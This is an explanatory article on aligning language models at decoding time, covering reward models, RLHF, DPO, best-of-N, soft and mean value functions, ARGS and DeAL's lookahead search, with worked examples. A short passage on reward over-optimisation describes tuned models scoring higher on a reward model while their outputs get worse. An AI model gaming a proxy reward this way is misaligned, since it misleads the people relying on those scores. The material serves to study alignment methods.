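# Aligning language models during decoding: DeAL and guidance by implicit and explicit value functions

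## Generating text, scoring it and fine-tuning on the scores

Decoding-time alignment steers a language model's answers toward what people want, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, while the model generates them. Fine-tuning, which is more common, changes the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) before anyone uses it. Decoding-time methods leave the weights unchanged and change which words are chosen. Many of them use a value function, which estimates from a partial answer how good the finished one will be. *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) treats decoding as a search and gets this estimate by looking ahead. Other researchers train a separate network to produce it or derive it from the probabilities of two existing models. Both fine-tuning and decoding-time alignment use a model that assigns probabilities to text and a score for the text it generates.

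### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given a prompt x and the tokens generated so far (the prefix), the model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by about 2.7. Many decoding-time methods work by adjusting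 individual logits in this way. The probability of a whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

The model supplies probabilities, and a decoding algorithm uses them to pick the tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that this only approximates the most probable sequence. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A and ends with a sequence of probability 0.30, although the best sequence beginning with B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping the n most probable partial sequences at each step. With n = 2, it would have kept B.

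Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability. A temperature setting first sharpens or flattens the distribution, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature nears zero. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens.

Text can be probable under a language model without being good. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), greedy decoding works well enough in translation and summarisation but tends to produce awkward, repetitive sentences in stories and dialogue. A harmful answer can also be highly probable. Aligning a model therefore requires a score from a source other than the model's own probabilities.

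### Turning comparisons into a reward

The usual source of the score is human comparison. Relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note. A labeller reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that the chance of one beating the other depends only on the gap between their scores:

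P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward model is a network that learns to output r. It is typically a copy of a language model with an extra layer that produces a single number. For each pair, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser, training minimises the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the network gives the preferred response a score of 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the gap of 1 corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.73 that the labeller would choose as they did, and the loss is 0.31. Had the labeller chosen the other response, the predicted probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and the training step would have changed the scores much more, in the opposite direction. If the preferred response leads by 3, the loss falls to 0.05, so pairs that the network already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly affect it.

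A reward model's training loss depends only on the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shift the scores so that the human-written reference summaries average zero. More important for decoding, labellers compare finished responses, so the loss doesn't directly constrain the score of a partial one. Reward models also pick up biases. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on edits that improved a summary while shortening it, the larger model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

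### The RLHF objective, PPO and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a model to earn more reward without moving far from where it started. The starting point is the base model, also called the reference model and written π_ref. If π is the model under training, the aim is to maximise

average reward r(x, y) of responses from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses that π generates. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows as π concentrates on responses that are rare under π_ref. For example, if a base model gives each of two answers probability 1/2 and tuning raises one to 3/4, the divergence is 0.13. The coefficient β sets how much the reward must rise to offset a given increase in divergence.

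The penalty guards against reward over-optimisation, in which optimising for a higher reward score makes the outputs worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers with weaker and weaker penalties and asked labellers to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse even as the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. Over-optimisation can affect any method that strongly optimises an imperfect reward, whether or not it changes the model's weights.

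Proximal policy optimization (PPO) pursues the objective by trial and error. The model generates a response, the reward model scores it at the end, and the training program subtracts the penalty, β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for that response. PPO then changes the weights in small steps, so that choices that led to a better result than expected become more likely. A second network, trained alongside the first, estimates the expected result. PPO takes a lot of compute; Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to tune a model of 6.7 billion parameters. It also does not remove the problem of over-optimisation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and tuned against only one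 of the two. The two sets of scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum but needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known solution. The model that maximises the RLHF objective is

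π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. But one can solve the equation for r and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, and since both responses answer the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the model's own probabilities:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

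When training starts, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 0.50. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability while halving the loser's, the prediction rises to 0.53. Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with more weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The log-ratio in the loss itself acts as a reward, which is the basis for implicit value functions.

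### Best-of-N

The simplest method that doesn't change the weights is best-of-N. The base model generates N complete responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL divergence from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. In the example of two equally likely answers, best-of-2 returns the better one 3/4 of the time, so the divergence is 0.13, while the formula gives 0.19. As N grows, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit.

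Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-N gets a higher reward than a single response from the base model at most N/(N + 1) of the time. This ceiling is 94% for N = 16 and 99% for N = 128, so eight times the computation raises it by only about five points. People may not prefer the response with the higher reward.

Best-of-N is simple but hard to beat. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which it gained at least as much reward as reinforcement learning for a given KL divergence. But Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, observe that the user sees nothing until all N responses are complete, and that high rewards may require an unreasonably large N. A method that could score unfinished text could drop bad responses early.

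### Test material and judges

HH-RLHF is a set of comparisons that Bai and colleagues gathered in two parts, helpful and harmless. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The first round yielded 44,000 helpful and 42,000 harmless comparisons, and later rounds added mostly helpful ones. The two qualities conflict enough that a reward model trained mainly on one part does much worse than chance on the other. Bai and colleagues say that a reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. The labels are noisy, since the crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

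HarmfulQ is much smaller, with 200 questions. For *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had an OpenAI model write explicitly toxic questions, then removed near-duplicates. They labelled by hand whether each answer encouraged or discouraged the harm. HarmfulQ has no harmless questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues used prompts from HarmfulQ and both parts of HH-RLHF, and had human annotators judge the responses.

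The standard dataset for summarisation is TL;DR, which contains 123,169 Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it from a larger collection. Their labellers made 64,832 comparisons between summaries and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Versions of the data differ in size; *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists 93,000 training pairs.

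*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 respond to each, and used GPT-4 instead of human labellers to score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A common version of the dataset for training on pairs takes the response with the highest overall score as the winner and a random one of the other three as the loser. A model tuned on these pairs learns GPT-4's preferences, which are similar but not identical to human preferences.

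AlpacaEval 2.0 also uses a model as judge. For each of its 805 instructions, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better than a baseline answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length easily distorts the win rate. The baseline model scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to be detailed.

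Their remedy, the length-controlled win rate, estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then recompute the win rate with the length term set to zero. The range for the same test shrank to 41.9–51.6%, and the correlation with rankings from human votes on the website Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The measure can still be gamed somewhat. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length the instructions asked for. A gap of a few points between two methods may therefore reflect style as much as quality.

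### Why align during decoding?

Huang and colleagues first argue that alignment objectives differ between users and change over time, and that building each one into the weights means training and maintaining a separate model for it. With a reward applied during decoding, a user can change the objective, or the balance between two objectives, from one request to the next. Mudgal and colleagues likewise argue that methods that update weights leave little room to configure the reward, though they are efficient once the model is in use.

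Some users also cannot disclose their objective. For example, a company may have trained a reward model on confidential data and be unwilling to share it with the language model's developer, so the developer cannot use it for fine-tuning. However, many decoding-time methods need next-token probabilities, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that commercial providers did not give full access to them. A user with a private objective is therefore best served by a model with open weights or by best-of-N, which needs only finished text.

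Their remaining argument is that safety training sometimes fails. Users have found prompts that make safety-trained models give harmful answers, and a check during decoding might catch some of these answers. This supports adding guidance to a fine-tuned model rather than replacing fine-tuning.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) also cite the cost of training in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. Many users cannot afford to fine-tune a large model, whereas a reward model can be much smaller and can guide any number of base models. This saves money for someone who wants to try several objectives or models, but guidance adds computation to every response, and with heavy use that expense could exceed the one-time cost of fine-tuning.

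## What a value function is and how it sets the odds of the next token

A value function estimates a response's final reward from its prefix, and the estimate depends on how the rest of the response is generated. The mean value assumes that the base model continues alone, so a good start may still end badly. The soft value assumes that the best possible guidance continues to the last token, which can steer the response away from bad endings. The two values lead to different rules for choosing tokens.

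### From whole responses to single tokens

The optimum of the RLHF objective, π\*, gives each whole response its probability under the base model times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). To generate from π\* one token at a time, a decoder needs the probability of each possible next token z after the prefix y≤t. This is the total probability of all responses that begin with y≤t and then z, divided by the total probability of all responses that begin with y≤t. Both totals contain Z(x) and the base model's probability of the prefix, so these cancel. What remains is

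π\*(z | x, y≤t) = π_ref(z | x, y≤t) · E[exp(r/β) | y≤t, z] / E[exp(r/β) | y≤t]

where E is the average over the base model's completions of the text after the bar. The soft value expresses these averages in units of reward:

V_soft(y≤t) = β log E[exp(r/β) | y≤t]

Substituting it gives the optimal token rule:

π\*(z | x, y≤t) = π_ref(z | x, y≤t) · exp((V_soft(y≤t, z) − V_soft(y≤t)) / β)

A token becomes more probable than it was under the base model if it raises the soft value, and less probable if it lowers the value. With β = 0.25, a rise of 0.1 in the soft value multiplies the token's probability by about 1.5. A decoder needs to add only V_soft(y≤t, z)/β to each token's logit, because V_soft(y≤t) is the same for every candidate and cancels in the softmax.

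*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule from reinforcement learning. In this derivation, the soft value is also the largest value of average reward minus β times the KL divergence that any model could achieve from that prefix onward. It is therefore what a model would achieve if guidance continued perfectly until the response ended.

### Why nobody computes the soft value exactly

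The average in the soft value covers every possible completion. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to come, there are 10^80 completions. Rashid and colleagues write the exact token probability as a ratio of two sums over completions and note that the number of terms grows exponentially with the length of the response. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) gives a recursion in which exp(V_soft/β) for a prefix is the average of exp(V_soft/β) over its one-token extensions. But the recursion has to start from the finished responses, so it does not reduce their number.

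The exponential makes the soft value hard to estimate reliably by averaging over sampled completions. Suppose that one completion in 100 earns a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and β is 0.1. The soft value is 0.54, but about 60% of the time a sample of 50 completions will include none that earn the reward, and the estimate will be 0. That would be almost right for the mean value, which is 0.01.

Zhou et al. and Zhao et al. therefore train networks to approximate the soft value or a quantity that determines it. Zhao et al. also reduce the dependence on any single estimate by generating several partial responses in parallel, dropping those with low estimated values and duplicating those with high ones. They use the true reward to set the weights at the last step, so their estimate of Z(x) is right on average even if the intermediate values are wrong.

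### The mean-value rule of Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues use the plain average of the reward over the base model's completions:

V_mean(y≤t) = E[r | y≤t]

Their objective concerns one token at a time. After a given prefix, it asks for the next-token distribution π that maximises

average of V_mean(y≤t, z) over tokens z from π − V_mean(y≤t) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence covers only the next token. Theorem 2.1 in their paper states that the unique solution is

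π(z | x, y≤t) ∝ π_ref(z | x, y≤t) · exp(V_mean(y≤t, z) / β)

If q is the distribution on the right, scaled to sum to one, the objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ q). The KL divergence is smallest when π = q, so this choice of π maximizes the objective.

This rule has the same form as the optimal token rule, with one value swapped for the other, but it solves a different problem. Its objective counts the benefit of guiding the next token and assumes that the base model writes everything after it. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that this is more restrictive than the sequence-level objective of RLHF and DPO. In practice, their decoder guides every token, so the mean value underestimates the guided model's eventual reward. However, the mean value is easier to learn, since the reward of a single sampled completion is an unbiased estimate of it.

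### A two-token example

Suppose the base model is equally likely to begin with token A or token B. A response that begins with A always gets a reward of 0.5. After B, the base model's second token leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Let β be 0.25.

The mean value is 0.5 for both tokens, so the mean-value rule leaves the odds at 50:50. The soft value of A is also 0.5, because its reward is certain. The soft value of B is 0.25 · log((e^4 + 1)/2), or about 0.83. Dividing each soft value by β and exponentiating gives weights of 7.4 for A and 27.8 for B, so the odds become 21:79.

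B has the higher soft value because guidance can still affect the second token after B is chosen, raising the chance of the good ending from 50% to 98%. The average reward after B is then 0.98, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.15 leaves 0.83. The table shows the results when each rule guides both tokens.

| | Base model | Mean-value rule | Soft-value rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0.5) | 50% | 50% | 21% |
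| B, good ending (reward 1) | 25% | 49% | 78% |
| B, bad ending (reward 0) | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence from base model | 0 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Reward minus β · KL | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The soft-value rule necessarily scores highest on the RLHF objective. The mean-value rule gets more than half of the possible improvement and moves less than half as far from the base model as the soft-value rule does.

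The choice of value function can also change which of two tokens has the higher value. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the left branch always earns 0.1, while the right branch earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, so its mean value is 0.05. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that as β approaches zero, the mean-value rule always goes left and earns 0.1, while the soft-value rule always goes right and then picks the ending that earns 1. The soft value approaches the mean value as β grows and the best reachable reward as β shrinks, so the two rules agree when β is large. In this example, the soft value of the right branch is 0.08 at β = 1, still below the left branch's 0.1, but it rises to 0.33 at β = 0.25.

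According to Theorem 4.2, the mean-value rule can also end up further from the base model than the soft-value rule if the base model rarely goes left. However, the divergence that Zhou and colleagues give for the soft-value rule covers only the first choice. Picking an ending with a probability of 0.05 adds another log 20, or about 3.0.

They also compared the two kinds of value on mathematics problems, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, guidance from a value network with 1 billion parameters raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 69.1% to 77.8% with the mean value (KL divergence 6.39) and 78.4% with the soft value (KL divergence 2.65). On MATH, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 43.9% to 45.3% with the mean value (KL divergence 26.8) and 46.7% with the soft value (KL divergence 8.69).

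The arithmetic of the two rules helps explain why the divergences differ so much more than the accuracies. When the reward is always 1 or 0, both values increase with the probability of success, so they rank tokens in the same order, but the rules shift the odds by different amounts. If β = 0.1, the default in these experiments, and two tokens lead to success 80% and 40% of the time, the soft-value rule multiplies the odds in favour of the better token by 2, and the mean-value rule multiplies them by 55. The small gain in accuracy is harder to attribute because the method of Zhou and colleagues also trains its network differently, and such choices changed accuracy by a point or two in their ablations.

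### When the gamble concerns harm

The soft-value rule is optimal for the RLHF objective, but it can favor a token that may lead to a very bad ending. Suppose the bad ending after B is seriously harmful, with a reward of −10 instead of 0. The mean value of B drops from 0.5 to −4.5, and the mean-value rule practically never chooses it. The soft value of B still rounds to 0.83, so the soft-value rule still chooses B 79% of the time. This happens because the exponential makes the harmful ending's contribution to the average negligible. If a good ending has reward r and probability p, the soft value cannot fall below r − β log(1/p), however bad the other endings are.

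This works if the decoder can reliably avoid the harmful ending later. With exact values, the harmful ending would almost never follow B. But if the values are accurate for the first token and useless for the second, the base model's probabilities determine the ending. Then 39% of all responses are harmful under the soft-value rule, compared with almost none under the mean-value rule. For example, an answer to a dangerous question might open with general background, which could lead to a useful warning or to instructions. The soft value of this opening is high because the warning could follow, but that is justified only if later guidance prevents the instructions.

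The soft-value formula that Zhou and colleagues prove relies on the decoder being able to influence every uncertain continuation. Within a response, the decoder can do this because each new prefix is the old one plus the chosen token. The formula doesn't hold for a user's next message or for readers' reactions to a finished answer. In the general equations they start from, chance outside the model's control enters as a plain average, with no added value for steering it.

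Some researchers are more cautious than the mean. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, choose among finished responses when people disagree about them. They treat satisfaction R as varying from rater to rater and rank responses by a mirror image of the soft value, which in the notation used here is

−β log E[exp(−R/β)]

Zou and colleagues prove that this equals the worst-case average satisfaction when an adversary can shift the distribution of raters but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. They apply the formula to raters, not completions. Applying it to completions in the original two-token example would give B a value of 0.17 and change the odds to 79:21 in favour of A.

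*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) takes a similar approach to diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise in steps. It replaces the average cost with a mix of the average and the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost in a chosen fraction of worst cases. Once the threshold for the worst cases is fixed, only the value function has to change, not the pretrained model. Existing guided samplers can therefore use this more cautious objective, but the right threshold still has to be found.

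For harmlessness, the mean value is the safer choice unless there is good reason to trust that later tokens will be guided well. The soft value is better suited to tasks such as mathematics, where a failed attempt does little harm and one good completion is enough.

### ARGS and the reward model as a stand-in

Instead of training a value function, a decoder could apply an existing reward model to the unfinished text. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, do this with a reward model trained on full responses. At each step, the base model proposes its k most probable next tokens. The reward model scores the prefix with each candidate v attached, and the decoder computes

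score(v) = log π_ref(v | x, y≤t) + w · r(x, y≤t, v)

The greedy version takes the token with the highest score, and the stochastic version samples from a softmax over the scores. The formula matches the two value rules, except that the weight w replaces 1/β and the reward of the text so far replaces the value.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on HH-RLHF, using LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on the preferred responses as the base model. Their reward model ordered 74.58% of validation pairs correctly. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, greedy ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding. This figure is weak evidence of better quality, because the same reward model guided the decoding and measured the result, and because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary, so a percentage gain has no fixed meaning. GPT-4's judgments are better evidence. It preferred the ARGS response or called a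 tie on 64.33% of 300 prompts.

As the weight w increased, the average reward rose and then fell, even though the same reward model guided the decoding and scored the responses. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a high weight favours short-term rewards. We would expect this if a prefix's score differs from its value. For example, if a response states a myth before correcting it, its first ten words may look bad but still have a high value. A reward model that scored only the text so far would steer the decoder away from that response.

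### What training on full responses leaves undetermined

Rashid and colleagues argue that scores for unfinished text may be meaningless. They state in Theorem 1 that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses may assign arbitrary scores to partial ones.

The proof splits the reward of a response into contributions from its tokens, so the score of a prefix is the sum of its tokens' contributions. Training on full responses constrains only the total. A response of 100 tokens supplies one equation for 100 unknowns, and many sets of contributions satisfy it. In the extreme case, the last token contributes the whole reward and every other token contributes zero. Such a model would rank finished responses perfectly but give every prefix a score of zero, so ARGS would generate exactly as the base model does until the final token.

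The theorem describes what the loss permits, which is not necessarily what a trained network does. A reward model applies the same weights to all text, and the responses in its training data vary in length, so it may well generalise to unfinished ones. Rashid and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of summaries. They cut ten pairs to 25% of their length, ten to 50% and ten to 75%, and left ten whole. Two people then picked the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of those cut to 25%, 50% and 75%. Each figure is based on ten pairs at most, and fewer after ties were removed, so the results are consistent with the theorem but are weak evidence for it.

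### The repair and the two policies behind it

To keep the reward model from scoring prefixes arbitrarily, Rashid and colleagues train it on prefixes as well, giving each prefix the "preferred" or "rejected" label of its full response. With unlimited data, the gap between two prefixes' scores then reflects how often responses that start with one beat responses that start with the other. But Theorem 3 in their paper shows that these scores still do not reproduce RLHF.

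To see why, write s(y≤t) for the learned score of a prefix, and treat prefixes of length t as if they were complete responses. RLHF with s as the reward would give

π_t(y≤t) = π_ref(y≤t) · exp(s(y≤t) / β) / Z_t

A different length gives a different policy, the technical term for a model's distribution over outputs. When the decoder adds s/β to the logits, the probability of the next token is proportional to

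π_t(y≤t) / π_(t−1)(y≤t−1)

This ratio has the same form as an ordinary conditional probability, except that its numerator and denominator come from different policies, which may assign different probabilities to the same prefix.

The two-token example shows the disagreement. Suppose the preference data contain the two endings of B equally often and the labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model. B then beats A 62% of the time when it ends well and 38% of the time when it ends badly, an average of 50%. A and B therefore get equal learned scores, and the policy for length 1 chooses each half the time. The policy for length 2, which uses the final rewards, starts with A 21% of the time and B 79% of the time. If the harmful ending has a reward of −10, decoding with the learned scores would choose B about 4% of the time. This rate is between the soft-value rule's 79% and the mean-value rule's near-zero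 rate, because a comparison records that B lost but hardly by how much.

Rashid and colleagues call the ratio a necessary trade-off for guidance that is both tractable and free of arbitrary scores. That is true of exact computation, but their proof also shows that the mismatch would disappear if s were the soft value. The policies for all lengths would then assign the same probability to any given prefix, and the ratio would be the exact RLHF token rule. The mismatch therefore comes from the scores that their training produces. A network that approximated the soft value well would come close to a single RLHF policy.

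### Why ARGS can still work

ARGS doesn't need an accurate value for every prefix, only a reward model that tends to favour continuations that end well. It compares k continuations of the same prefix, so an error that affects all of them equally cancels out. The base model's log-probability also keeps the text fluent when the reward scores are uninformative.

The evidence suggests that reward models trained on full responses can also tell better partial responses from worse ones, though weakly at first. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by cutting both responses in each HH-RLHF pair to the same length. The reward models scored the preferred response higher in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50, where guessing would give 50%. No score could reach the 100% that Xie and colleagues treat as ideal, because the same opening can lead to a better or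 a worse response. ARGS still beat ordinary decoding in the paper's tests. Its win-or-tie rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 56% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 53% with an 8-billion-parameter one, on a scale where the base model counts as 50%.

*InCo-DPO* (2025) sampled five responses per UltraFeedback instruction and found a correlation of 0.81 between the reward of the first 100 tokens and the final reward. That figure is probably too high for the present purpose, because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, which made their two rewards identical, and because easy instructions can raise both rewards at once. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) avoided the second problem by comparing responses to a single prompt, and still found a positive correlation. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) tested 50 HH-RLHF prompts and found that the correlation rose steadily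 as the responses grew longer.

*TreeBoN* (2024) found less encouraging results. The reward fluctuated so much from sentence to sentence that a response with a low partial reward could still finish with a very high one. Even when the correlation across many responses is positive, the errors on individual ones can be large. All these tests also compare responses that have already diverged, whereas ARGS must rank candidates that differ in one token.

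The point where a partial response ends also seems to affect how well a reward model can score it. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) cut responses where the base model is very uncertain about the next token, which tends to be where one unit of meaning ends and another begins. On HH-RLHF, rewards at these points ranked responses more accurately and correlated more strongly with the final reward than rewards at fixed intervals did. They conclude that an ordinary reward model comes close to the base model's mean value function on such segments. ARGS, by contrast, scores the text after every token, so most of its scores fall in the middle of a phrase.

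## DeAL: decoding as a search with lookahead

Unlike ARGS, DeAL has the base model generate further tokens after each candidate token before scoring the text. Huang and colleagues present this as a search through possible responses. They estimate each candidate's value from these continuations instead of training a value function, so the objective can be anything that a program or a reward model can score.

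### States, actions and an adjustable start

A search problem has a start state, actions that lead from one state to the next, and a goal. In DeAL, a state is the prompt and the tokens generated so far, and an action appends one token. The search ends when the model generates its end-of-text token or the response reaches a maximum length. The base model assigns a probability to each action, and a separate function scores how well the text meets the objective, such as including certain words or avoiding harm.

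The start state can also be adjusted. Huang and colleagues split the prompt into a task instruction, such as a request to summarise an article, and an optional alignment instruction, such as a limit of ten words. Changing the alignment instruction shifts the probabilities of all the tokens that follow, so it affects which responses the search is likely to reach.

The space of possible continuations is too large to search in full. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier lookahead method in *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* and note that choosing each token by its best possible future is NP-complete, so no efficient exact method is known. DeAL therefore considers only a few tokens at each step and one future for each.

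### One step of the algorithm

Suppose the response so far has t − 1 tokens. DeAL chooses the next one as follows:

1. It takes the k tokens that the base model considers most probable.
2. The base model continues greedily from each of them for up to l more tokens.
3. A heuristic function h scores each extended text.
4. DeAL ranks the candidates by log P(y≤t | x) + λ · h(x, y≤t+l), where y≤t ends with the candidate token and P is the base model's probability.
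5. It keeps the best candidate, throws the continuations away and moves on to the next token.

With beam search, DeAL keeps several candidates in the last step. If it keeps only one, all the candidates share their earlier tokens, so their log-probabilities differ only because of the new token. The strength λ sets how much probability DeAL trades for a better score.

For example, suppose the task is to write a sentence with the words "kettle", "morning" and "tea", and the text so far is "She filled the kettle". The function h is 1 if the extended text contains all three words and 0 otherwise. With k = 3, λ = 1 and invented probabilities, the candidates might look like this:

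| Next token | Probability | Greedy continuation | h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.50 | put it on the stove. | 0 | −0.69 |
| with | 0.30 | water for her morning tea. | 1 | −0.20 |
| before | 0.05 | sitting down. | 0 | −3.00 |

Greedy decoding would take "and", but DeAL takes "with", as it would for any λ above 0.51, the difference between the two log-probabilities.

The greedy continuation began with "water", so "water" is the most probable token at the next step. Its lookahead repeats the successful sentence, so it also has the highest possible h, and DeAL selects it. The same happens at every later token. Before any lookahead succeeds, every candidate has h = 0 and DeAL selects the most probable token. With a yes-or-no goal of this kind and a single kept candidate, DeAL can therefore depart from greedy decoding at most once per response.

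A graded score, unlike Huang and colleagues' all-or-nothing keyword check, removes this limit. In *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024) score a text by the fraction of required words it contains, so two words out of five give 0.4. Each token that adds another required word raises the score, so the search can collect the words one at a time.

### A value estimate from a single rollout

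A rollout is a continuation generated only to evaluate a prefix. DeAL's h estimates the prefix's value from one rollout. Unlike a sampled completion, a greedy rollout does not give an unbiased estimate of the mean value. If l is long enough to reach the end of the response, h is the exact reward of the greedy response from that prefix, but it contains no information about other possible responses.

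This can make the estimate very sensitive to small changes in probability. In the earlier two-token example, the good and bad endings after B were equally likely. If the good ending had a probability of 51%, a greedy rollout would give B a value of 1, and at 49% it would give B a value of 0. The mean value would move only from 0.51 to 0.49, and the soft value would hardly change. Even if the bad ending were seriously harmful, the rollout at 51% would miss it.

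Whether that is an error depends on how the decoder writes the rest. Almost half of the responses beginning with B would be harmful if it sampled from the base model, but none would be if it continued greedily. DeAL is close to continuing greedily. When it keeps one candidate at each step and its lookaheads always reach the end, the finished response scores at least as high as the greedy response would have. This is because the greedy token is always among the candidates and has the highest probability, so another token can replace it only if that token's lookahead scores at least as high. The predicted reward therefore never falls from one step to the next. The guarantee applies only to the score h, which may be a poor measure of quality.

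The rollout's score is thus a lower bound on what DeAL will get from a prefix, and the bound can be too low. In the kettle example, "and" has h = 0 although "She filled the kettle and made her morning tea" would pass. The rollout missed that sentence because "put" was more probable than "made". This does little harm, since "with" also leads to a good sentence. The harm is greater when all the rollouts fail and success requires two or more improbable tokens, because h then does not favor the first of them.

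The guarantee also fails when the lookahead stops before the end of the response. A reply might open with a safety warning and move on to dangerous instructions after the last token of the lookahead. Its opening would score well, and by the time the lookahead reached the instructions, the best candidates might all lead to them. With a learned reward, a short lookahead also leaves the problem of scoring unfinished text, and tests by Xie and colleagues suggest that a few dozen more tokens help only modestly.

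Lu and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of using more rollouts. They compared a greedy lookahead with several continuations from beam search and with several sampled ones, taking the best continuation in each set. Taking the best instead of the average moves the estimate from the mean value toward the soft value at a small β. They tested the methods on CommonGen, a benchmark in which a model must write a sentence about an everyday scene using a given set of words. With a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task, the three kinds of lookahead covered between 97.6% and 97.8% of the required words, and human ratings of overall quality ranged from 2.58 to 2.60. The additional rollouts brought no clear benefit, but the same search without lookahead already covered 97.7% of the words, which left little room for improvement in coverage. Lookahead did raise the quality rating, which was 2.50 without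 it.

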